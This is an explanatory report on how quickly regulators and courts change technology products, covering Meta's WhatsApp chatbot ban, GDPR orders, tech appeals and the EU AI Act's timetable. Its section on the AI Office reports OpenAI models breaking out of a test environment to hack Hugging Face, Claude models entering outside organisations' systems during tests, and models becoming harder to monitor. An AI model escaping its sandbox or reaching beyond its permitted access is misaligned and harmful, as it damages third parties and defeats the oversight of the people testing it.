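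The Italian Competition Authority moved first because it had been investigating since July 2025 whether Meta abused its position by building Meta AI into WhatsApp. On 25 November it added the new terms to that case and began a procedure for an interim order. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* explains that Meta had a week to submit its arguments. The authority's order, *A576* (2025), published on 24 December, required Meta to suspend the terms in Italy immediately. That was 29 days after the procedure began and 22 days before existing providers would have lost access.

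The European Commission opened its own case on 4 December, covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). It published *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) on 9 February, 25 days after the ban took full effect. The Commission's preliminary view was that WhatsApp was probably dominant among messaging apps and that Meta was probably abusing this by refusing access.

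The complaints have no public dates, so the table counts from the day Meta published its terms.

| Date | Step | Days since previous step | Days since the new terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2025 | Meta publishes the new terms | – | 0 |
| 25 November 2025 | Italy begins its interim procedure | 41 | 41 |
| 4 December 2025 | Commission opens its case | 9 | 50 |
| 24 December 2025 | Italian interim order | 20 | 70 |
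| 15 January 2026 | Ban reaches existing providers | 22 | 92 |
| 9 February 2026 | Commission's objections | 25 | 117 |
| 4 March 2026 | Meta offers paid access | 23 | 140 |
| 15 April 2026 | Supplementary objections | 42 | 182 |
| 5 May 2026 | Oral hearing | 20 | 202 |
| 9 June 2026 | Commission's interim order | 35 | 237 |
| 16 June 2026 | Deadline to comply | 7 | 244 |
| 13 July 2026 | ChatGPT back on WhatsApp | 27 | 271 |

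The Commission took 187 days from opening its case to issuing the order, more than six times as long as Italy's procedure. More than half of that time came after Meta changed its terms in March, because the Commission then had to assess the new policy, send further objections and hear Meta's reply. A company that revises its product late in the procedure can therefore delay an order, even unintentionally.

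The Digital Markets Act did not offer the Commission a quicker route. The Act allows interim measures against gatekeepers such as Meta, but only for an apparent breach of a specific obligation, and Steptoe found no obligation that fitted. The closest one requires messaging services to work with each other, but doesn't require them to admit AI assistants.

### Paid access

Meta had already responded to the Italian order by introducing a pricing scheme for rival chatbots in Italy, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. On 4 March 2026, 23 days after the Commission's objections and two days after sending its written reply, Meta extended paid access to the rest of Europe. Rivals could return for 12 months if they paid, according to Digital Watch's *EU competition scrutiny pushes Meta to reopen WhatsApp AI access* (2026).

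This was the first dated product change outside Italy. The European Commission's *Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures* (2026) reports its preliminary view that the fee had the same effect as the ban, so a simple count that treated the case as resolved after 140 days would be premature. The Commission also extended its case to Italy, in cooperation with the Italian authority, which brought the arrangement that had followed the Italian order under the same scrutiny.

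Teresa Ribera, the commissioner responsible for competition, said in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that the fee was too high for rivals to sustain economically. The Commission's press releases don't give the amount, so outsiders can't use them to check this claim.

The rivals' behaviour partly supports the Commission's view. ChatGPT came back only after the order, and Poke announced its return two days after it. But both companies had known since April that the Commission intended to make access free. That gave them a reason to wait rather than pay, so their absence is weaker evidence about the fee than it seems.

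The dispute was partly about how Meta charged, as not all the rivals objected to paying in principle. Poke's maker was open to "reasonable" charges and preferred a price per user to a price per message, according to Ferrari and Crofts (2026), in *Poke available again on WhatsApp in Europe after EU action*. A per-message fee can cost the maker of an assistant far more than it would cost a shop that sends delivery updates, because an assistant that holds long conversations sends many messages.

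Meta made further concessions before the order, but they did not satisfy the Commission. In May the company offered a month of free access (Morningstar, *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*, 2026), and it had paused the rollout of its new policy by the time the Commission acted (Crofts, *Meta gets EU interim injunction to keep WhatsApp open for AI bots*, 2026).

Meta first changed the terms in March, but rivals did not regain the access they had lost until June, so a base rate should record both dates.

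### The order and what followed

The European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the WhatsApp terms that applied before 15 October 2025 (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). Under those terms, general-purpose assistants faced no limits and paid no fees.

Meta appears to have complied in substance. Shortly after the deadline, Steptoe noted that nobody had publicly confirmed that access had been restored. But Poke had already said it would return, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe* (2026) reported that people could use ChatGPT on the app from 13 July without an account. OpenAI may have needed the extra weeks to restore its own service, so the July date doesn't show that Meta was late. No similar report covers every company that Meta had removed, such as Microsoft and Perplexity.

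ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp only in the European Economic Area, so this counts as a change in one region under the categories used earlier. The order had no visible effect on WhatsApp users elsewhere.

Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to its lawyers, Slaughter and May (2026). Their notice mentions no request to suspend the order in the meantime. The appeal may have little effect on the product, because the order lasts three years at most and the General Court took about four years to rule on each of Google's two big competition appeals. An early suspension, as in IMS Health, would have a much larger effect.

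### Brazil

Brazil's competition authority also acted quickly, but a court undid its interim order almost immediately. Norton Rose Fulbright dates the order to 12 January 2026, three days before the ban took effect for existing providers. PPC Land gives 25 January, which would be after that. The earlier date is more likely to be right because Norton Rose Fulbright links to the authority's own press release.

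The authority found signs that WhatsApp was dominant in Brazil, where 99% of smartphone owners have it installed, and set a fine of 250,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. Kirkwood reports that Brazilian users kept access to rival chatbots as a result. But a federal court soon suspended the order at Meta's request, ending Meta's legal obligation to keep the exemption. The order came quickly but may have preserved that access only briefly.

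### Norway's urgent order against Meta

The GDPR has an equivalent power in Article 66, which lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another country's authority leads the case. Italy's block on ChatGPT showed how fast such a power can work against a company with no EU base. Norway, which applies the GDPR although it is outside the EU, used Article 66 against a company with an EU base.

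Norway's data protection authority, Datatilsynet, wanted to stop Meta from tracking people's behaviour to choose adverts without their consent. The law was already fairly clear. The Irish authority had ruled against Meta's first legal justification at the end of 2022, after the "forced consent" complaint, and Meta had switched to a second. On 4 July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice cast serious doubt on that one too.

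Datatilsynet issued its order ten days later, on 14 July. The order barred Meta from this kind of advertising on Facebook and Instagram in Norway from 4 August unless users consented, and from 14 August Datatilsynet fined it one million kroner (then a little under €90,000) for each day of non-compliance. Meta said at the start of August that it intended to move to consent, but didn't do so immediately. It asked an Oslo court to halt the order and lost in early September.

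Because the order could last only three months, Datatilsynet asked the European Data Protection Board to make the ban permanent across Europe. The Board agreed on 27 October, 105 days after the Norwegian order, and told the Irish authority to impose the ban. In November Meta began offering users a choice between accepting tracking and paying.

That change came within four months of the urgent order, but about five and a half years after noyb's original complaint. Norway could act quickly partly because Ireland, the Board and the Court of Justice had already spent years on the legal question. The Commission had no such earlier work to rely on in the WhatsApp case.

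In both cases Meta responded by charging for what the regulator wanted. It let rivals pay for access to WhatsApp and Facebook users pay to avoid tracking. The Commission objected to both arrangements, under different laws.

### The case against using the power more often

An authority that acts on a first impression will sometimes be wrong. If the Commission eventually clears Meta, the company will have carried its competitors' chatbots for free for up to three years, and the order has no obvious way to compensate it. Courts have suspended two of the orders described here, one against IMS Health and one in Brazil. Two cases are too few to give an error rate, and companies are more likely to challenge weak orders, but the suspensions suggest that the risk is real.

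Waiting can also be a mistake. Ribera argued that without the order the market could have "tipped", meaning that one assistant might have become so entrenched that no later ruling could restore competition. Foundem, the price-comparison site that closed a year before the Google Shopping decision, is an example of this risk. The choice depends on which error is easier to reverse. A company that wins its case can start charging again, but a ruling in a start-up's favour can't reopen it after it has run out of money.

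The harm is less obvious for the biggest rivals. Meta said the Commission wrongly assumed the interface was a key channel for chatbots. It also argued that WhatsApp's business platform wasn't built to carry them and that competitors could reach people in other ways (UPI, 2026). OpenAI certainly could, but a small company whose assistant runs mainly inside messaging apps has fewer alternatives, and companies like that made the complaints.

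Meta made the same point about size in its reply to the order, saying the Commission had let "OpenAI and some of the largest companies in the world" use a paid product for free. It called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay", according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). The argument has some force, since the order helps large companies as much as small ones and Poke's maker accepted that some charge could be fair. But the order restored terms that Meta itself had given AI companies until it changed its policy.

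The Commission's reply relies largely on that last point. Ribera said that Meta didn't have to build anything new, only go back to what it had been doing. She added that the order was not protectionism, since half of the complainants were American. The Commission published the full decision on 20 October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that paid access had solved the problem.

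The legal question is still open. Steptoe notes that authorities can more easily show an abuse when a company withdraws access it has already given than when it refuses access for the first time. The Wolters Kluwer article goes further and argues that the EU court's recent *Android Auto* judgment makes Meta's terms unlawful, because Meta built the interface for other companies to use. Steptoe still expects the final decision to depend on whether rivals need WhatsApp or only find it attractive, and Meta's case is strongest on that point.

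The delay caused by rights of defence is the hardest to reduce. The hearing and the second round of objections slowed the Commission down, but they also let Meta answer the case against its revised policy before the order took effect. In February Norton Rose Fulbright expected the Commission's planned reform of Regulation 1/2003 to shorten the procedure, perhaps by allowing only written arguments in very urgent cases, and to leave the harm test mostly unchanged. That would speed up orders but give companies less opportunity to correct a mistake.

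An interim order also weakens the pressure to finish the main case, since the complainants already have what they asked for. Ribera said the order would end by June 2029 at the latest and that she hoped to decide the case before then. If this investigation takes almost four years, the average Kirkwood cites for such cases, it will end in late 2029. Unless the Commission renews the order, which it can do if that is necessary and appropriate, Meta could start charging again several months before the case is decided.

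## Do decisions and product changes survive appeals and workarounds?

Courts have cut or annulled several of the largest fines on technology companies, but they have usually agreed that the company broke the law. Most product changes have outlasted the appeals. A change is more likely to fail because the company replaces the disputed practice with a similar one, limits the change to one country, or lets the old problem return than because of an appeal.

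### What an appeal does to the clock

An appeal always postpones the end of a case, but it postpones the product change only if the company doesn't have to comply during the appeal.

A company that appeals in the EU courts must still comply with the decision unless a judge suspends it, and judges rarely do. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the General Court* (2026) show that the General Court closed 39 requests for interim measures in 2025 and granted one, in a dispute over public procurement. It dismissed 28, including the only one about digital markets or services, and the other ten ended without a ruling. The requests range from staff disputes to sanctions, so one in 39 is only a rough guide to a technology company's chances. The duty to comply during an appeal explains why Google changed its shopping results in 2017, seven years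 before it lost its last appeal.

In Ireland, an appeal automatically suspends a data protection fine but not an order to change something, so a company that wants the order paused must ask a judge, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* explains. In the Data Protection Commission's *Fines*, a list last updated in April 2026, 11 of the 13 entries for technology companies were awaiting an appeal and the commission had collected the other two. It had collected 19 of the remaining 22 entries, which were mostly fines on public bodies and smaller Irish organisations.

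The Irish Times' *How Ireland's regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) counts slightly differently and finds that companies went to court over 13 of 15 decisions. The oldest unpaid fine, €225 million against WhatsApp, dates from August 2021. The Irish Times reported in January that, according to the commission, many of the other unpaid fines depended on that case, which had reached the EU's Court of Justice.

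In a similar British case, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined TikTok £12.7 million in 2023 over its handling of young children's data. TikTok argued that the ICO needed a court's permission first, because the app exists to encourage artistic expression and the law protects artistic uses of data. Two tribunals rejected this argument, in July 2025 and July 2026, according to Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026). TikTok then dropped its appeal and agreed to pay, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026). The dispute over this preliminary question delayed payment for about three years.

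### How long appeals take and who wins

The General Court took an average of 42.6 months to give judgment in competition cases in 2024 and 32.5 months in 2025. A further appeal to the Court of Justice took 15.1 months on average in 2025, across all subjects, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*. At the 2025 pace, a case that goes through both courts would last about four years. Google's two finished appeals each took more than seven years, so the average understates how long the largest cases take.

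Future appeals may be quicker because the General Court had only 21 competition cases pending at the end of 2025, down from 96 four years earlier. But its pending cases about digital markets and services rose from none in 2022 to 16 at the end of 2025. Companies can ask for a faster procedure, but the court refused both requests it received in competition cases in 2025.

There is no official count of how often regulators win. The closest figure comes from the Court of Justice, which wholly or partly set aside the lower court's ruling in 171 (18%) of the 948 appeals it closed from 2021 to 2025. Those appeals cover all subjects, including trademark disputes, and sometimes the regulator is the one appealing, so 18% isn't the rate at which regulators lose. The eight decisions below are more relevant, but they are a much smaller sample.

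| Decision | Finding that the company broke the law | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Google Shopping, EU, 2017 | Upheld | €2.42 billion, upheld |
| Google Android, EU, 2018 | Mostly upheld | Cut from €4.34 billion to €4.125 billion |
| Intel, EU, 2009 | Mostly annulled | Cut from €1.06 billion to €237 million |
| Amazon, Luxembourg, 2021 | Largely upheld | €746 million, annulled |
| Clearview AI, UK, 2022 | Undecided | £7.5 million, undecided |
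| TikTok, children's data, UK, 2023 | Stands, as TikTok dropped its appeal | £12.7 million, payable in full |
| OpenAI, Italy, 2024 | Annulled because Italy was the wrong country to decide | €15 million, annulled |
| TikTok, data transfers, Ireland, 2025 | Upheld | €530 million, undecided |

The finding that the company broke the law survived wholly or largely in five of the eight cases. Only two of the fines survived intact. Courts cut two and annulled two, and two are undecided.

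These are well-known cases, not a random sample. The list leaves out, for example, the General Court's 2024 annulment of the EU's €1.49 billion fine over Google's AdSense advertising contracts. Competition authorities in Europe have brought more than 60 cases against the five largest American technology companies, according to Cullen International, and many ended in settlements that nobody appealed.

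The count also depends on when it is made. Intel's fine stood in full in 2014, Clearview won in 2023, and Amazon lost in 2025, but a later court reversed each of those results.

### Intel

The European Commission began investigating the chipmaker Intel in 2004 after complaints from its rival AMD, according to LexBlog. In May 2009 it fined Intel €1.06 billion for trying to shut AMD out of the market for computer processors.

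In 2014 the General Court rejected Intel's appeal against the Commission's decision. Three years later, the Court of Justice annulled that judgment and sent the case back. In 2022 the General Court annulled most of the decision because the Commission hadn't sufficiently proved some of the conduct. The Commission appealed and lost in October 2024.

Only the "naked" restrictions survived. These were payments to computer makers to cancel or delay products that used AMD's chips. In September 2023 the Commission issued a new decision on these alone, with a fine of €376 million. In December 2025 the General Court upheld that decision but cut the fine to €237 million, because the restrictions affected relatively few computers and there was a 12-month gap between some of them (the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Microprocessors market* (2025)).

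Intel's fine fell by 78% in the 16 years and seven months after the first decision. Macfarlanes' *Intel saga may finally be at an end* puts the whole dispute at more than 25 years, which must include some time before the Commission's investigation began.

This litigation could not have changed Intel's behaviour, because the conduct in the Commission's case ended in December 2007, well before the first decision. The courts were deciding how much Intel should pay and how regulators must prove this kind of abuse. The case shows how long appeals can last, but it is poor evidence of how long a product change takes.

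### Amazon

Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021 for how it used people's data to target adverts, and ordered it to comply with the GDPR. A court upheld the fine in March 2025, as the Law Society of Ireland's *Amazon considers appealing record €746m fine* (2025) reports. A year later, Luxembourg's Administrative Court annulled it.

The court still agreed with most of the CNPD's findings. It rejected Amazon's claim to a "legitimate interest" in using the data, a legal basis that doesn't require consent. It also held that Amazon hadn't told people enough about what it was doing with the data.

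The court overturned Amazon's fine because the EU's Court of Justice had changed the rules after the CNPD's decision. An authority must now assess whether a company was at least negligent before fining it. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, the CNPD hadn't done this, and the court also faulted it for not assessing whether a fine was proportionate. The CNPD must now do both assessments and could fine Amazon again. Other authorities that fined companies without examining fault before the change may face the same problem.

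According to CNPD (2026), Amazon had complied with the order to change its practices before the court's hearing, so the judges treated that part of the dispute as over. The regulator has an interest in presenting the case as a success, but it attributes this point to the court. It doesn't say when Amazon made the change, which could have been at any time during almost five years of litigation.

Amazon changed its advertising practices and paid no fine. Similarly, in the Italian ChatGPT case, nobody has reported that OpenAI reversed its changes after the annulment. A company has little reason to undo a change after winning in court if the court hasn't ruled that the old practice was lawful.

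### TikTok

Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €530 million in spring 2025 over remote access to European users' data by staff in China, and gave it six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

TikTok appealed, and the High Court granted its request to pause the order on 13 November 2025. According to PPC Land's *TikTok wins delay on order blocking China data access during appeal*, the judge accepted that there was a possible threat to the rights of 159 million European users. But he found that TikTok's losses would be almost impossible to calculate and might be unrecoverable, because Irish law protects the commission from lawsuits.

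The commission challenged the pause, but Ireland's Supreme Court left it in place on 30 April 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *Supreme Court dismissed Data Protection Commission appeal*, 2026). The court did confirm a demanding test for such pauses, under which a company must show that it has a strong case, according to Matheson's *Raising the Bar*.

That June, the High Court upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law but cancelled the order and sent it back to the commission. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok Decision* (2026) describes two errors. The commission had refused to consider an expert opinion on Chinese law and hadn't explained why TikTok's new privacy measures didn't justify a milder order.

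Any new sanctions would require a fresh process, and TikTok could appeal again (Halpin, *Irish regulator reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling*). TikTok is also still challenging the fine, and the Irish court will have guidance from the EU's Court of Justice (Newman, 2026, *TikTok to see more clarity on GDPR fine calculation from EU court*). More than five years after the inquiry opened, the transfers case has produced no payment or binding order.

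The inquiry may still have produced one small change. The commission also found that TikTok's October 2021 privacy policy didn't name China among the countries involved. TikTok added that information in its December 2022 policy, 15 months after the inquiry opened and more than two years before the decision. The appeal did not affect this disclosure.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a face-search company, has ignored its European fines and bans and is the clearest example of a company that European regulators struggle to reach. It collects photographs from the internet and sells searches mostly to American police. Italy, Greece and France each fined it €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. All four countries' authorities also told it to stop using the data of people in their countries. Nobody has reported that any of these measures changed its database.

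Clearview did appeal in Britain, where the ICO fined it £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal overturned both in October 2023. 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment* explains that the tribunal accepted that data protection law could apply to a foreign company that monitors people in Britain, but held that the law did not cover the kind of activity Clearview carried out. Clearview had argued, in part, that it worked for foreign police forces and governments.

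The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It accepted three of the ICO's four grounds and sent the case back to the first tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law. But in December Clearview received permission to appeal the jurisdiction question to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). More than three and a half years after the fine, the tribunals had ruled only on whether the ICO had the power to impose it.

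Even a complete victory for the ICO might achieve little. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, notes that Clearview has no presence in Britain and no British police clients. It needs Europeans' photographs, which it can collect from abroad, but not European customers. Italy could at least shut DeepSeek out of its market, because the chatbot needed Italian users, but blocking Clearview's website would not remove anyone's face from its database.

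### How a change can fail to last

Four kinds of failure recur, apart from defeat in court and outright defiance:

- A substitute practice can have the same effect as the old one, which was the Commission's preliminary view of Meta's WhatsApp fees.
- A change can apply in one country or region only, as with Italy's ban on DeepSeek and the Commission's order on WhatsApp.
- A company can keep the practice but claim a new legal basis for it, as Meta did with its behavioural adverts.
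- The problem can return, or never quite disappear, as with Grok's sexualised deepfakes.

A switch to a new legal basis is the hardest of these failures to spot, because the only visible change may be a paragraph in the company's privacy policy. The authority may then need to start again, which gives the company more time even if it also loses the argument over the new basis.

A temporary change can still be useful. When Meta ended its pause in AI training, training began with some of the protections that the pause had produced.

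### Do quick changes last less well than ordered ones?

Companies seem likely to make small, reversible changes under pressure and more durable ones after a formal decision. The table lists 18 cases to test this. A change counts as lasting if the company appears to have kept it and the regulator in the same case didn't reject it or demand more.

| | Appears to have lasted | Ended, proved inadequate or never happened |
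|---|---|---|
| Change made before a formal decision | ChatGPT's notice, opt-out and age check; TikTok Lite's rewards; X's halt to using posts to train Grok; Gmail's cookie choices; Google's payments for exclusive search installation | Meta's pause in AI training; Microsoft's first separation of Teams; Apple's first new app store rules; Meta's less personalised adverts; Meta's WhatsApp fees; Grok's image restrictions |
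| Change required by a formal decision | Google Shopping; Google Android; Amazon's adverts; *Der Standard*'s consent choices | Meta's legal basis for adverts; TikTok's data transfers; Clearview's database |

Five of the 11 early changes (45%) appear to have lasted, compared with four of the seven that a formal decision required (57%). That difference is too small to mean much. The Commission found in July 2026 that Google still favoured its own service, and counting Google Shopping as a failure for that reason would reduce the second figure to 43%, slightly below the first.

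The evidence is also thin because all the cases are well known, and "lasted" often means only that nobody has reported a reversal. Grok's restrictions have had less than a year to fail, compared with eight or nine years for the Google changes. A fair test would check each product at fixed intervals after its change, such as six months and two years.

The two groups seem to fail in different ways. The early changes mostly failed because they were too small, and some companies, such as Microsoft and Apple, then made larger ones. The three ordered changes failed because the company found another legal argument, obtained a delay in court or ignored the regulator.

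## Do rules that apply before launch work sooner than cases brought afterwards?

A law with a fixed start date can change many products at once, without a complaint, an investigation or a court case, because companies prepare for the date. But passing such a law and putting it into effect can take as long as a large case. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose AI models five years and three months later, in August 2026. An average EU competition case takes about five years. The EU has also postponed most of the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems until December 2027 and August 2028.

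New laws are sometimes much faster than enforcement cases. An EU ban on AI tools that digitally undress people began to apply eleven months after the Grok scandal, while the Commission's case against X over Grok was still open.

### Changes without a case

Apple opened iPhones in the EU to rival app stores on 5 March 2024, two days before the Digital Markets Act's deadline for gatekeepers. The Commission had not yet investigated any company for breaking the Act, and didn't have to prove anything about Apple's conduct first. Six gatekeepers faced the same deadline, which a case against one company could not have achieved.

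The Commission had proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020, so even this change took more than three years from the proposal. Some of the changes were also inadequate, and the Commission began investigating Apple, Google and Meta in March 2024. A start date can produce a first change across a whole industry, but regulators may still need to bring cases to get adequate changes.

The AI Act's rule on marking AI-generated content has had a similar early effect. Since 2 August 2026, companies that release a new system for generating text, images, audio or video must mark its output in a form that software can detect. Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet, reported that month that more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed a voluntary code on how to do this. OpenAI said its watermarks and embedded labels now also covered audio. It had been labelling images since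 2024, so the law probably explains the timing and breadth of the change better than the decision to label.

### The AI Act's dates

The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers added them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and agreed the final text in December 2023. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, they signed the Act on 13 June 2024 and published it on 12 July. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages.

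| Part of the Act | Date set in 2024 | What happened | Time from the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Started on time | 3 years 9 months |
| Duties for general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2025 | Started on time | 4 years 3 months |
| National contact points for enforcement | 2 August 2025 | Eight of 27 countries had reported one by March 2026 | Incomplete after almost 5 years |
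| Powers over general-purpose AI models | 2 August 2026 | Started on time | 5 years 3 months |
| Marking of AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Started on time for new systems; older ones had until 2 December 2026 | 5 years 3 months, or 5 years 7 months |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and education | 2 August 2026 | Moved to 2 December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
| High-risk AI in products such as lifts and toys | 2 August 2027 | Moved to 2 August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |

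For general-purpose models, counting from the release of ChatGPT is fairer, because lawmakers wrote those rules largely in response to it. The duties started 32 months after the release, and the powers to enforce them started 44 months after it.

In the year between those two dates, companies had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce, so it relied on their goodwill to examine models. OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported. Anthropic was slower to give EU institutions access to its Mythos model. A Commission spokesman said the Commission would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Anthropic later offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access.

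### Postponement as part of the lag

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk duties as part of a package to simplify digital laws. Lawmakers separated the AI part from the rest and hurried it through so that it would take effect before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The EU's member governments adopted it on 29 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the high-risk duties would have started, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The process took 250 days, compared with more than three years for the original Act.

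According to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the rules were delayed because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. It also says that starting on time would have raised costs too much to be justified. A notice from Malta's data protection authority, IDPC's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation*, says the new dates will help ensure that the standards are ready before the rules apply.

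The argument is partly reasonable, because a company that has to comply before anyone has written the standard may spend heavily on the wrong thing. But standards bodies and governments were responsible for the delays in writing standards and setting up authorities, and the people who lose out when the rules are postponed are those whose job applications or exam results a high-risk system assesses.

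The postponement also exempts more systems, because the Act covers a high-risk system that is already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin. A company that starts selling a tool for screening job applicants in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements, whereas under the old timetable it would have had to meet them from the first sale. The exemption may not last long for AI products that change often, but that depends on what counts as a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

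Three of the seven dates in the table held, mostly those on which a prohibition, duty or power could simply begin. The dates that slipped depended more on someone else finishing preparatory work. The pattern is rough, because the duties for general-purpose models started on time even though the code of practice explaining them arrived about ten weeks late, in July 2025.

The new dates for the high-risk duties still depend on the same standards and national authorities, so another delay is possible. The Commission has until August 2027 to publish guidelines on how the Act fits with existing product law, a year before those duties apply to products. In forecasts, a rule's official date is best treated as the earliest likely date for it to change a product.

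### The AI Office's first four months

The Commission's AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. A few days before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. The two counts may cover slightly different staff.

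The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, 22 days after its powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a first-hand account by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU. News reports appeared on 26 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that day that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, as saying that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, which fits Mätzler's date.

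The requests covered security, safety and copyright. Companies whose models pose a "systemic risk" got additional questions. The AI Office had 36 evaluators for the more than 30 companies it questioned, and some of those companies have many models.

The AI Office already had an urgent problem. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Later that month, Anthropic announced that some of its Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

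Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the Hugging Face attack. Foo (2026) reported on 31 July that Commission officials said both companies had told them before going public. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. The officials were better placed to know, though they had a reason to show that the new law was working.

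On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for AI companies to get their models under control, and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies over the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said that month that the AI Office was asking companies about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the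 two companies.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act covers the incidents, because it exempts research and testing. If they are right, a law designed to reduce risks before a product's release does not cover the laboratory work in which these risks appeared. But the exemption applies only to work done before a model goes on the market, so the Act's coverage may depend largely on which models were already on sale. The AI Office could also try to rely on the systemic-risk rules, which require companies to protect their models adequately against cyberattacks and theft.

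By late November the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. An open letter from three civil society groups urged EU leaders to support the full range of measures, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

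No public report describes a fine, a corrective order or a product change resulting from these requests. Four months is too soon to call that a failure, since the quickest of the Commission's three fines under the Digital Services Act took 19 months. The AI Office can also fine a company for refusing to answer (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), which should make it easier to keep an investigation moving.

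### The ban on nudification tools

In early January 2026, Grok was producing about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, according to Euronews (2026). On 15 January, 57 members of the European Parliament from across the political spectrum asked the Commission to ban tools that generate such images under the AI Act (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act*, 2026). Negotiators agreed on a ban in May and added it to the same amendment that postponed the high-risk duties. The ban took effect on 2 December (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

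The lag was 334 days, counting from India's ultimatum to X on 2 January.

| Step | Date in 2026 | Days since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| India's ultimatum to X | 2 January | – |
| 57 MEPs call for a ban | 15 January | 13 |
| Lawmakers sign the amendment | 8 July | 174 |
| Amendment enters into force | 27 July | 19 |
| Ban starts to apply | 2 December | 128 |

More than a third of that time was a transition period to let companies adapt. xAI announced restrictions on Grok within 12 days of the ultimatum, so the law was far slower than public pressure and the threat of blocks. But it was faster than the formal cases, and it applies to every company that offers such a tool in the EU.

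However, eleven months is a poor base rate for new laws. When the scandal broke, the Commission had already proposed an amendment to the AI Act, and lawmakers needed to pass it before August for other reasons. Without that proposal, they would have had to start a new law from the beginning. The ban was also popular and fairly narrow, unlike most AI regulation.

The AI Act's new ban covers tools made to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It also covers general image generators if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from them and the company has no reasonable safeguards. Using an AI tool to make these images also breaks the rule. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026).

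But the ban on images of adults covers only realistic pictures of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the images that caused the January scandal put women in bikinis, and a tool that made only those would probably be legal. In that respect, xAI's restriction on editing real people into revealing clothing goes further than the law.

The EU's ban does cover images that the earlier cases could not. Ofcom could not investigate images that people made on Grok's own website and kept, but the ban applies to what a tool produces, regardless of where someone posts the result. The amendment also puts the AI Office in charge of systems whose underlying model comes from the same company or group, which appears to include Grok.

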